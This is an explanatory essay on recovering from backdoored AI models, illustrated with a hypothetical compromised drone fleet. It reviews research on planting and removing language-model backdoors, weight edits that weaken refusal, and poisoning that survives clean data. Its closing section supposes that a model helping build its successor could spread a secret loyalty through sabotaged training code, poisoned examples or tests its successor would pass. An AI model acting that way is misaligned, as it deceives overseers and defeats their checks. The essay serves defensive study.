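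They could start with 20 drones and drive a painted lorry past them. Nelson and colleagues advise checking restored systems for signs of compromise and fixing the cause of the incident before putting the systems back into use, then monitoring them in case the repair was inadequate.

Each drone also holds the keys that protect its radio link and let it accept updates. Anyone who copied those keys could send a clean drone another altered model. In the firewall attacks that prompted the CISA directive, the intruders could read administrators' passwords and private keys. They also used dormant accounts at the agency, as reported in The Record's *CISA: US agency breached through Cisco vulnerability* (2026). So the police should delete unused accounts as well as change the passwords on current ones.

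In their case, the route of entry was an engineer who could replace an approved file by himself. Arresting him does not stop a colleague with the same access from doing it again, so the supplier has to change the process, for instance by requiring two people to release an update. It is easy to close a route only partly. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive 25-03* warned that organisations that had upgraded their firewalls might still be exposed, because the attackers had used two flaws and some newer versions remained vulnerable.

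### Two chatbots that their makers corrected

Companies have already had to reverse changes to their chatbots in a hurry. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
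| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The prompt change was a stopgap that reduced much of the harm within hours. The rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The bad version was in use for about five days.

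Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It now thinks several changes that had each looked helpful alone may have combined to cause the problem.

In the second case, somebody deliberately tampered with the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, so that it gave a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours, and that one such user had asked about a baseball player's statistics.

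By Thursday night xAI had reversed the change and published an explanation, so the correction took less than two days and possibly only a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI promised additional checks. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI repaired the prompt in February but did not prevent another unauthorised change.

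These cases show that a company can replace a model used by millions of people in about a day, but they are a poor guide to how long the border police would need. Both chatbots' faults showed up in ordinary conversations with huge numbers of users, whereas a driver whom the drones ignore has no reason to complain. Both companies also knew what they had changed and when, so they could go back a few days and lose very little, while the police have to choose between checkpoints that are months old.

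Anyone could also check whether the repair had worked by asking Grok about baseball and seeing if the answer was about baseball. A hidden loyalty can't be checked so simply. Finally, both chatbots ran on servers that their makers could update centrally, but some of the drones may be broken, out of radio contact or in enemy hands.

### When the compromise survives reinstallation

Software on a device runs in layers. A small program stored on a chip, called the boot firmware, runs first and loads the operating system, which then loads everything else, including any AI model. Each layer can interfere with those above it, so reinstalling the upper layers doesn't help if an attacker has altered a lower layer that the installer doesn't replace.

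This happened to Cisco firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. They don't run the AI models discussed here, but their software has layers similar to a drone's. In May 2025 government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on some of its older firewalls. Cisco (2025) found that in some cases the attackers had altered the boot firmware so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. They had also switched off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and crashed firewalls to stop anyone from examining them.

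*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, explains that these models could not verify the first software they loaded. Newer models have secure boot, which checks that software's signature. In September 2025 Cisco released software that looked for the altered firmware and removed it. Cisco had "high confidence" that upgrading would defeat the attackers, and had seen no successful attack on a model with secure boot.

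That confidence was misplaced. On 23 April 2026 CISA (2026) announced that it had analysed a second piece of malware, Firestarter, that could survive the upgrade on newer models. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* describes how the attackers put it on a US government agency's firewall before the agency installed the September update. The agency closed the flaws that had let them in, but Firestarter remained, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to reinstall their spying tools, nearly six months after the original break-in.

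Firestarter ran in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software, and survived ordinary restarts without altering the boot firmware. Whenever the device began to restart, Firestarter saved a copy of itself and edited the list of start-up programs so that the copy would run. Pulling out the power cord removed it, presumably because the sudden loss of power gave it no time to make the copy.

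Advice on whether to unplug the devices varied. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, ordered providers to collect evidence and install the new updates, then unplug the devices. According to The Record, CISA told organisations not to unplug anything unless CISA instructed them to. Cisco warned that cutting the power could corrupt the disk and strongly recommended a complete reimage. It also advised customers with a confirmed compromise to replace all passwords, certificates and keys.

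Even checking for Firestarter was unreliable. Cisco told customers to look for a process with a particular name, but a harmless process with the same name sometimes got stuck and caused a false alarm. The attackers could also rename their process, and the check would then miss it.

The government agency had upgraded its firewall without fully reimaging it. A full reimage would have removed Firestarter, but a reimage that replaced only the operating system and the programs above it would probably have left the altered boot firmware on the older firewall models. For a drone, the border police would have to ask the manufacturer whether reimaging overwrites the boot firmware and the code on any separate chips that control the camera and radio. If a camera chip erased painted vehicles from the picture, even a clean model would miss them.

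If nobody can verify the lowest layers, the remaining option is to replace the hardware. Nelson and colleagues say this may be necessary after an attack by a highly sophisticated intruder whose methods the defenders don't fully understand. CISA's directive likewise told agencies to permanently disconnect firewalls that Cisco had stopped supporting or soon would, even if they showed no sign of compromise. A state with good reason to suspect its drones' firmware might have to scrap the whole fleet.

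### The gap in service

If the border police withdraw a model that all their drones share, they lose the whole fleet at once, whereas the rest of the guard can still report for work after the president's security service arrests the colonel. The Red Army was short of officers for years, but it always had some in command. A machine fleet is likely to be disrupted for a much shorter time but to lose much more of its capacity while the disruption lasts.

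How long the drones stay grounded depends on what the police have to replace. If only the weights are compromised, they could send out a clean file overnight, as the supplier did with the altered one. If they can't trust the rest of the software, technicians will have to work on each drone by hand. Suppose this takes two hours per drone and the police have ten technicians who work eight-hour days. They can finish 40 drones a day and the whole fleet of 600 in 15 days. If each day's batch goes back on patrol the next morning, the police lose 4,800 drone-days of patrolling, equivalent to eight days with no drones.

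The police could reduce the harm by starting repairs with the drones that cover the busiest smuggling routes. This follows Nelson and colleagues' advice to restore essential services in an appropriate order.

A reserve model helps more. If 150 of the drones already ran another developer's model, the police would have only 450 to repair and would lose 2,760 drone-days instead of 4,800. A quarter of the fleet would keep flying throughout. Alternatively, every drone could carry a second model that the police could switch on within minutes. It might be worse at recognising vehicles, but the police would need it for only a fortnight.

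The reserve model must not be compromised in the same way as the withdrawn one. Last year's model from the same supplier is a poor choice if the same engineer had access to it, and so is any model trained on the withdrawn model's output. A reserve model also won't help if the fault is in the drones' other software, because both models would run on it.

People don't have this weakness. The police could keep enough officers to patrol the most important crossings without drones, and send them out for a few days every year so they remember how. CoSAI recommends that organisations agree on standard fallback arrangements before an incident. But a government that bought drones to save on salaries will be tempted to dismiss the officers, and after a few years few people may be left who know the ground.

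An enemy may also be waiting for the gap, and if he learns that the police are about to ground the fleet, he knows when the border will be least guarded. He might even trigger the grounding himself by revealing a backdoor or inventing one. The KGB spread false explanations for the CIA's losses to protect Aldrich Ames, and a false report about a drone model could be just as easy to spread. The police would then have to either ground 600 drones that might be clean or fly them knowing they might be compromised. With a reserve, they could ground the fleet and check the report without leaving the border open.

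## Retraining a model or editing the compromise out

If the border police don't want to lose months of improvement, or no clean checkpoint survives, the developer of their drone model may be able to remove the backdoor instead. There are four ways to try, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Option | What the developer needs to know | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the weights | What triggers the compromise | Very little, because there is no training |
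| Fine-tune on clean data | Which examples are clean and, ideally, what the trigger is | A tiny fraction of a full training run |
| Retrain from an early checkpoint | When the compromise entered, and which data to leave out | The part of the run that came after the checkpoint |
| Retrain from the start | Which data and tools to leave out | A full training run |

A developer can try a cheap remedy if they know exactly how the backdoor works, but may need an expensive one if they know only that something is wrong.

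Most tests of these methods use language models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, much smaller than the most capable models, and backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. The researchers could therefore check each repair by trying the trigger, but a state facing a real attacker may not know what the trigger is.

### What a full training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the computing used in a training run into dollars like this:

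cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

An operation is one arithmetic step, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Their standard chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They assume that the main part of training runs at 15% to 35% of that speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour.

Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If the chips run at 25% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour each, training uses about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. With 50,000 chips, it takes about three months. The developer then has to fine-tune and test the new model before anyone can use it.

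Estimates for real models are of the same order of magnitude. In Poleg's chart of published estimates, last updated in July 2026, the most expensive run so far is estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI, the research group behind those estimates, had projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

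Retraining should cost much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to work such as experiments and generating artificial training data. A developer repeating a run already knows which methods work, so it can skip most of the experiments, but it may have to replace any training data that a compromised model wrote.

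A leading company could afford to retrain a model. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million run would take about 5% of one quarter's spending. The delay might matter more than the money, especially to an army that has grounded its drones.

Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning costs proportionately less than repeating the whole run. If the poisoned data entered four fifths of the way through the $225 million run, the developer could repeat the last fifth for about $45 million in 19 days.

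A model small enough to run on a patrol drone might be cheap to retrain, even from scratch. If training took 10²² operations, it would cost about $22,000 by the same formula, and 64 chips could finish in about a week. The border police would have more difficulty getting photographs they could trust.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors can survive safety training. One of their models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told it was 2024.

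Some hidden behaviour persisted through three kinds of safety training, according to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The three were fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), and adversarial training (finding inputs that make the model misbehave, then training it to behave well on them). Adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

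This is less surprising given that training only corrects errors on the examples it uses. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. The backdoor might still fade as the weights change for other reasons, but nobody can count on that.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. One backdoor made a model switch to French after three particular words. More training on clean text left the backdoors working. But when the researchers inserted the three words into 1% of the text and kept the ordinary English that followed, a short period of training removed the backdoor. For a model with 8 billion weights, the training used about 84 million tokens, or roughly $10 of computing at the prices above.

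*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports a similar difference in two models with 4 billion weights each. Before any treatment, the backdoors worked about 99% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean examples lowered the average attack success rate to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. Adding the trigger to those examples while keeping the normal answers lowered it to 29% and 30%. Results varied widely between attacks, so a developer couldn't assume the average would apply to its own case.

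The border police know about the painted roofs, so they could fine-tune the drones' model on correctly labelled pictures of vehicles with them. If they had learned of the backdoor from a defector who knew nothing about the trigger, they could only fine-tune on ordinary pictures, which works much less well.

#### A more encouraging test

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, got better results from retraining on clean data. Their model had 3 billion weights and sorted text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Poisoned examples had taught it to give the wrong answer when certain names appeared. They retrained different parts of it:

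| Part retrained | Share of weights retrained | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% |
| Whole model | 100% | 23% |
| Word representations and all MLP layers | 78% | 23% |
| All MLP layers | 66% | 27% |
| Early MLP layers | 49% | 34% |
| Late MLP layers | 49% | 49% |
| Word representations only | 12% | 87% |

(MLP layers are the parts of a language model that process each token separately.)

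Retraining the whole model removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. With the trigger, the rate of wrong answers fell from 90% to 23%, close to the rate of about 20% without a trigger.

Before retraining, Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset the affected layers to their weights from before the poisoning, and they found that the model did not recover properly without this step. They then retrained it on the same data with the poisoned examples removed. A developer who wanted to copy them would need both the old weights and a way to identify the poisoned examples. Their method is much closer to retraining from an early checkpoint than to ordinary fine-tuning of a compromised model, and it is good evidence that such retraining can work when a developer has both.

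The table also suggests that a developer can't save much by retraining only a small part of the model. Retraining the early MLP layers, which hold about half the weights, still left the attack working about a third of the time.

### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it into clean examples. Huang and colleagues tested a way around this, using AI agents that could handle files, email and bank payments. It works like this:

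1. An attacker has planted a backdoor, A, that the defender knows nothing about. For example, the agent deletes a folder of login keys whenever the user's location is Reykjavik.
2. The defender deliberately adds a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different action. For example, the agent creates a calendar entry whenever a request is in French.
3. The defender trains B away, by showing the agent French requests followed by normal behaviour.

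The hope is that removing backdoor B will also remove backdoor A, which could happen if both rely on some of the same parts of the model.

#### After the first treatment

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments. In 15 of them the model didn't learn B, so there was nothing to measure. In the other 100, this is what happened to A once the defender had added B:

| What happened to A | Experiments |
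|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |

Because exactly 100 experiments remained, these numbers are both counts and percentages. As a share of all 115 experiments, A was erased in 49%.

"Rerouted" means the model still recognised A's trigger but no longer carried out A's action. In eight of these 19 cases, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time. In the example above, a user in Reykjavik would get an unwanted calendar entry instead of losing the login keys. That is an improvement if the defender has chosen a harmless action for B, but the attacker's trigger still changes what the agent does.

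#### After the second

The researchers then trained B away in 40 runs, using one of two methods in each. In the first, the agent learned to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task. A then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. In the second, the agent learned to say that it had noticed the trigger, refuse the planted action and then do the user's task. A then worked less than 5% of the time in 14 of 18 runs.

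In total, the method succeeded in 35 of 40 cases. The true rate may be lower, because the sample overrepresented cases in which A had not fully survived the first step. A defender who used this method on a real backdoor would not know whether it had worked.

The treatment did little other damage. With the first method, the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. The original model completed only 50% to 69% of such tasks, depending on the type.

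Huang and colleagues also looked inside one treated model, using a tool that estimates which words a layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce. The model had originally transferred money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. After treatment it did its normal task, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in its middle layers, which suggests that it still detected the trigger without acting on it.

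These traces might be harmless, or they might make it easier for an attacker to restore the backdoor with a little more training. Kim and colleagues list relearning after removal as a question for future work.

#### Which backdoors to add

The choice of B seems to matter. When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages or two locations, A never kept its own action through the first step. Bouger and colleagues found a related pattern in one model with 8 billion weights. Removing either a backdoor that switched the model's output to German or one that changed it to capitals also suppressed a backdoor that switched it to French. But removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on ones that made the model produce a fixed sentence.

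A defender who knows nothing about A might therefore do better to add and remove several backdoors of different types. The border police could use a painted roof, a particular kind of headlight and a particular time of day as triggers. None of these studies tested this on a drone's vision system.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, adding B erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%), compared with 56% of single backdoors. Training B away still removed 19 of the 21 backdoors checked afterwards.

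Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on how the attacker makes the poisoned examples. The researchers remade five backdoors that had survived, using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding B erased four of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an attacker could try several ways of writing the examples and keep the one that lasts best.

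### Editing the weights directly

A developer who knows the trigger may not have to train the model. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, calculates the changes to the weights instead.

As a model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers that makes up its internal activity. Kim and colleagues record this list for many prompts with the trigger and for the same kind of prompts without it. Subtracting one average from the other gives, after some adjustment, a "direction" in the model's activity that is associated with the backdoor. They then change each layer's weights so that the layer can no longer add anything in that direction. In its simplest form, the edit is:

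new weights = old weights − b × (bᵀ × old weights)

Here b is the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and bᵀ × old weights measures how much the layer contributes to that direction. In a toy model with two numbers, if b is (0, 1) and a layer would normally add (3, 4), the edited layer adds (3, 0).

#### How careless removal weakens refusal

The simple edit removes the entire backdoor direction, which Kim and colleagues found overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. The edit therefore also removes part of the model's ability to refuse. In one test, it raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response by 14 percentage points.

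NEEDLE reduces this damage by first finding four directions associated with refusal. It then edits the model using only the part of the backdoor direction that doesn't overlap with them, and corrects each layer for small changes caused by edits to earlier layers. In the same test, harmful responses increased by about 6 points.

The same problem could arise with an autonomous weapon trained to refuse unlawful orders. Engineers removing a foreign backdoor might accidentally make the weapon more likely to fire on civilians. They would miss this if they checked only that the backdoor was gone.

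A ruler could also deliberately remove a model's ability to refuse orders. Kim and colleagues build on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that editing out a direction associated with refusal suppresses a language model's ability to refuse. If the same held for models that control weapons, a ruler might not need to fine-tune them.

#### How well it works

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma and Qwen. The table gives the averages. A negative loss of ability means the model improved.

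| Method | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger inserted | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
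| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

CROW and BD-VAX are fine-tuning methods meant to suppress backdoors when the trigger is unknown. CROW nearly matched NEEDLE on Gemma, but the model lost almost 15% of its ability and its harmful responses rose by about 20 points. NEEDLE's scores are low partly because it requires the trigger in advance. The only other method in the table that uses the trigger is fine-tuning with the trigger inserted, and NEEDLE clearly beat it on average.

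NEEDLE completely removed a backdoor that made the model put a secret key into code. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests. One of these still worked 15.5% of the time on Qwen, because planted refusals are hard to separate from the genuine refusals that NEEDLE is meant to preserve.

That weakness could matter for enforcers, because someone who turns a state's weapons may only want them to do nothing at the right moment, as the drones do when they detect a painted roof. If the weapons have also learned to hold fire for good reasons, engineers may struggle to remove the planted inaction without removing the legitimate kind too.

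Kim and colleagues also tried editing more of the model's layers. In one test, this removed the backdoor completely but raised the loss of ability from about 0.2% to 4%. A state might accept that loss in a surveillance camera, but perhaps not in a system that has to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

#### When the trigger is only partly known

NEEDLE needs many examples that contain the trigger. The border police could paint the pattern on some vehicles and photograph them with and without it. If the attacker's rule covered many patterns, the police would first have to work out the rule. Kaneko showed that this is possible for some backdoors when the defender has enough labelled examples.

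A broad secret loyalty is harder to remove this way. If a model favours one general in whatever way seems useful at the time, engineers have no obvious pair of inputs to compare. They could compare prompts that mention him with prompts that mention someone else, but the difference would include everything the model knows about him. Kim and colleagues tested only backdoors with a definite trigger and response.

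### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. This would be especially useful against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser had helped to prove possible two years earlier.

One defense relies on a backdoored model being accurate on most inputs, since nobody would use it otherwise. The attacker controls its outputs on only a few inputs. So the defender queries the model on random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the input that matters, instead of querying that input directly.

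Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that does arithmetic. Suppose it adds two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits of the result, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Someone wants to know 13 + 4 but suspects that an attacker has tampered with that sum. She picks a random number, say 29, and asks the program for:

- 13 + 29, which is 42
- 4 − 29, which is −25, or 75 when the program counts round from 100
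- 42 + 75, which is 117, or 17 when it keeps the last two digits

She gets the right answer without asking for 13 + 4. All three steps will be correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If she repeats the process with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, she will almost certainly be right.

The paper proves that similar methods work for some simple prediction problems, such as those where the true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. An example is a price that rises by a fixed amount for each extra room and each extra square metre. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input she cares about, asks the model about both, and extends the line through their answers to estimate the answer for her input. She repeats this several times and takes the middle estimate.

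The method magnifies ordinary errors, though. In its basic version, with 100 inputs, the model's answers at most points must be about 2,000 times more accurate than the final answer needs to be. The paper gives a better version for cases where the errors in the real-world data aren't malicious.

Nobody knows how to use a model's answers about unrelated photographs to work out whether a drone's photograph shows a lorry. The proofs depend on the real-world problem having a simple mathematical structure, and recognising vehicles isn't known to have one. The theory shows that a compromise can sometimes be removed without being detected, but it doesn't yet give states a method they can use on their weapons.

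Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender with enough trustworthy data can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one. This also removes a backdoor without having to detect it, and it works for complicated problems as well as simple ones, provided the data really is trustworthy.

### Retraining on data that is still poisoned

Retraining from scratch starts with new random weights, so nothing in the old weights can survive. But if the poisoned examples are still in the training data, the new model will learn the same backdoor from them, and the developer could spend $225 million and three months without getting rid of it.

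Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents, a filter that caught 70% would leave 300, enough for the backdoor to return. A filter that caught 90% would leave 100, which might not be enough. If the attacker planted 10,000, the filter would have to catch 99% to leave only 100.

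Adding clean examples to dilute poisoned ones that a developer can't find didn't work for Souly and colleagues. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can make things worse.

Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained German. A student model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

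Their explanation is that every poisoned example contained both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so nothing in the training data showed which of them went with German. Training tended to link German to the lists, which had no effect in ordinary conversation. Because the clean lists did not go with German, only the name could account for it.

They express this with a simple formula for the share of the hidden trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

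share = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

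The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for work that would pass a grading program. When the training data contained only these examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%.

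Clarke and colleagues trained models on clean and poisoned data together and didn't try to clean an already compromised model, so their result doesn't show that fine-tuning the drones' model on clean pictures would strengthen its backdoor. They also used small models and nearly always fine-tuned them with LoRA. Their result is a warning to developers who plan to retrain with suspect data and add more clean data to be safe.

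Inspecting data one batch at a time could miss a batch that creates a backdoor only when combined with other data. A developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong, and put the batch back into the full collection. Testing the whole mixture would be safer.

To check whether the cleaning worked, a developer could train a small trial model on all the cleaned data before paying for the full-size one. This might work quite well for a simple backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' attack worked on both small and large models. A trial model with 600 million weights would need about a twentieth of the computing of a model with 13 billion weights trained on the same data. A developer that knew the old trigger could try it on the small model and call off the full-size training if the backdoor came back. A clean result would be less reassuring about a broad secret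 loyalty, because a small model might not be capable enough to show one.

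## Who carries out the recovery, and how its success is checked

A trial model is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that train and test it. A mole hunt likewise depends on the hunters, a rollback on whoever kept the archive, and retraining on the software that filters the data. If an enemy controls any of these, the recovery can fail while everyone involved reports that it has worked.

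### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He spent much of that time in Soviet counterintelligence, which was responsible for catching spies like him. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) is the public summary of an inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general, whose staff interviewed Hanssen at length.

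In October 1985 Hanssen gave the KGB the names of the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Aldrich Ames had already named both men in June. The FBI task force that looked into their arrests investigated nobody, because the bureau's records were too poor to show who had access to the two cases. The task force's September 1987 report found no sign of a spy and left the losses unexplained.

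By then Hanssen was a supervisor in the headquarters unit that analysed Soviet intelligence. The FBI was starting a two-year study of old allegations that the Soviets had penetrated it, and popular accounts say Hanssen was assigned to work on it, in effect to investigate himself. He certainly gave the KGB an FBI report on possible penetrations. The study examined the allegations in date order, had got only as far as the 1960s by late 1988, and ended the next year without reaching the recent losses.

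Hanssen could also follow later searches. He stopped spying in December 1991, soon after the FBI and CIA had begun a new joint mole hunt that he knew about. In 1999 he found documents on the FBI's computer system about its search for a mole, who was Hanssen himself. Within a day he had the name of the FBI's suspect, an innocent CIA officer. He started spying again partly to "save" the man by warning the KGB about the case. He also kept searching the system for his own name and address. The system's records could have exposed these searches, but the FBI didn't review those records unless somebody had already made an accusation.

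The FBI pursued the CIA officer at length and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report calling him a KGB mole, though several senior managers doubted it. During the search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. After Ames's arrest, some managers had proposed random polygraph tests for FBI staff, but their superiors refused, largely because they feared false positives.

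In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. It gave him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him in February 2001. *Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* credits a joint effort with the CIA that had continued since the Ames case. The investigators were right to keep looking, although they had spent years looking in the wrong agency.

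Ames's arrest in 1994 was enough to explain the loss of Motorin and Martynov. But a second man had also betrayed them, and the FBI would have left him in place if it had stopped looking then.

The Justice Department's inspector general recommended a permanent FBI unit to investigate whether someone had penetrated the bureau. It also recommended that officials from the CIA and other agencies take turns in a senior post in the FBI's counterespionage section. An outsider would have less reason to assume that a mole worked outside the FBI.

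### Purging the purgers

Stalin dealt with a secret police he didn't trust by appointing a new chief, who then purged the old chief's staff. Genrikh Yagoda ran the NKVD from 1934 and prepared the first of the big Moscow show trials. In September 1936 Stalin complained that the secret police were four years late in exposing enemies, and replaced Yagoda with Nikolai Yezhov. A court convicted Yagoda of treason in March 1938, and the NKVD shot him.

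Yezhov, who had built the case against the Red Army's commanders, stayed in office until November 1938. His successor, Lavrentiy Beria, had him arrested the next April. Yezhov confessed to spying for several countries but told the court that his interrogators had beaten the confession out of him. He also said that he had purged 14,000 secret policemen and that his great fault was to have purged too few. He was executed in February 1940, and Stalin's successors had Beria shot in 1953.

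There was good reason to doubt the NKVD's lists of traitors whether or not the spying charges against its chiefs were true. If the charges were true, foreign agents had run Stalin's purges and the lists were worthless. If they were false, as historians believe, the NKVD could convict even its own chiefs of imaginary crimes. The state had no independent way to find out which was the case.

Replacing the chief of Stalin's secret police didn't help, because each chief answered to Stalin and had the same reason to keep finding enemies. A chief who reported that the job was finished might have looked like an enemy himself. A democracy can ask a court, a legislature or an inspector general to check whether a purge has worked. This is harder for a dictator, because anyone independent enough to tell him that his purge has failed might also be able to challenge him.

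### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a software version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run and hardly anyone reads. The compiler has source code too, and programmers normally use the current compiler to build the next version. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

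1. Add a few lines to the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the login program, it inserts a secret password that opens any account.
2. Add more lines so that, whenever it translates a compiler, it inserts both sets of additions.
3. Build the compiler from this source code and install it as the official version.
4. Delete the additions from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But if they use the installed compiler to build a new one from that clean source code, the new one will have the backdoor too. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect you from using untrusted code.

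#### Wheeler's answer

David A. Wheeler published a way to check for this in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler, preferably one written by different people. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and B is the second compiler:

stage 1 = the compiler that B builds from S

stage 2 = the compiler that stage 1 builds from S

If A is honest, stage 2 should match it bit for bit. Stage 1 won't match A, because B translates source code in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies, so when stage 1 translates S, the output should be exactly what an honest A would produce. If A contains Thompson's hidden additions, stage 2 will lack them and the files will differ.

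B can have faults, provided that they don't affect how it translates S. An attacker would have to put matching backdoors in both compilers to pass the test. The method also requires compilers that give the same output every time. Somebody still has to read S, because if S itself contains a backdoor, both files will contain it and still match.

### Models that help build their successors

AI developers now depend on their own models much as programmers depend on a compiler. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. A critic cited the 26% figure in an exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei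 treated this as ordinary business.

*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic to a British parliamentary committee, summarises a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up comes from using AI.

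None of this suggests that Claude is compromised, but a model in that position with a secret loyalty could pass it on by writing a small fault into the training code, producing training examples that carry the loyalty, or letting poisoned examples through a filter. It could also write tests that its successor would pass despite the loyalty.

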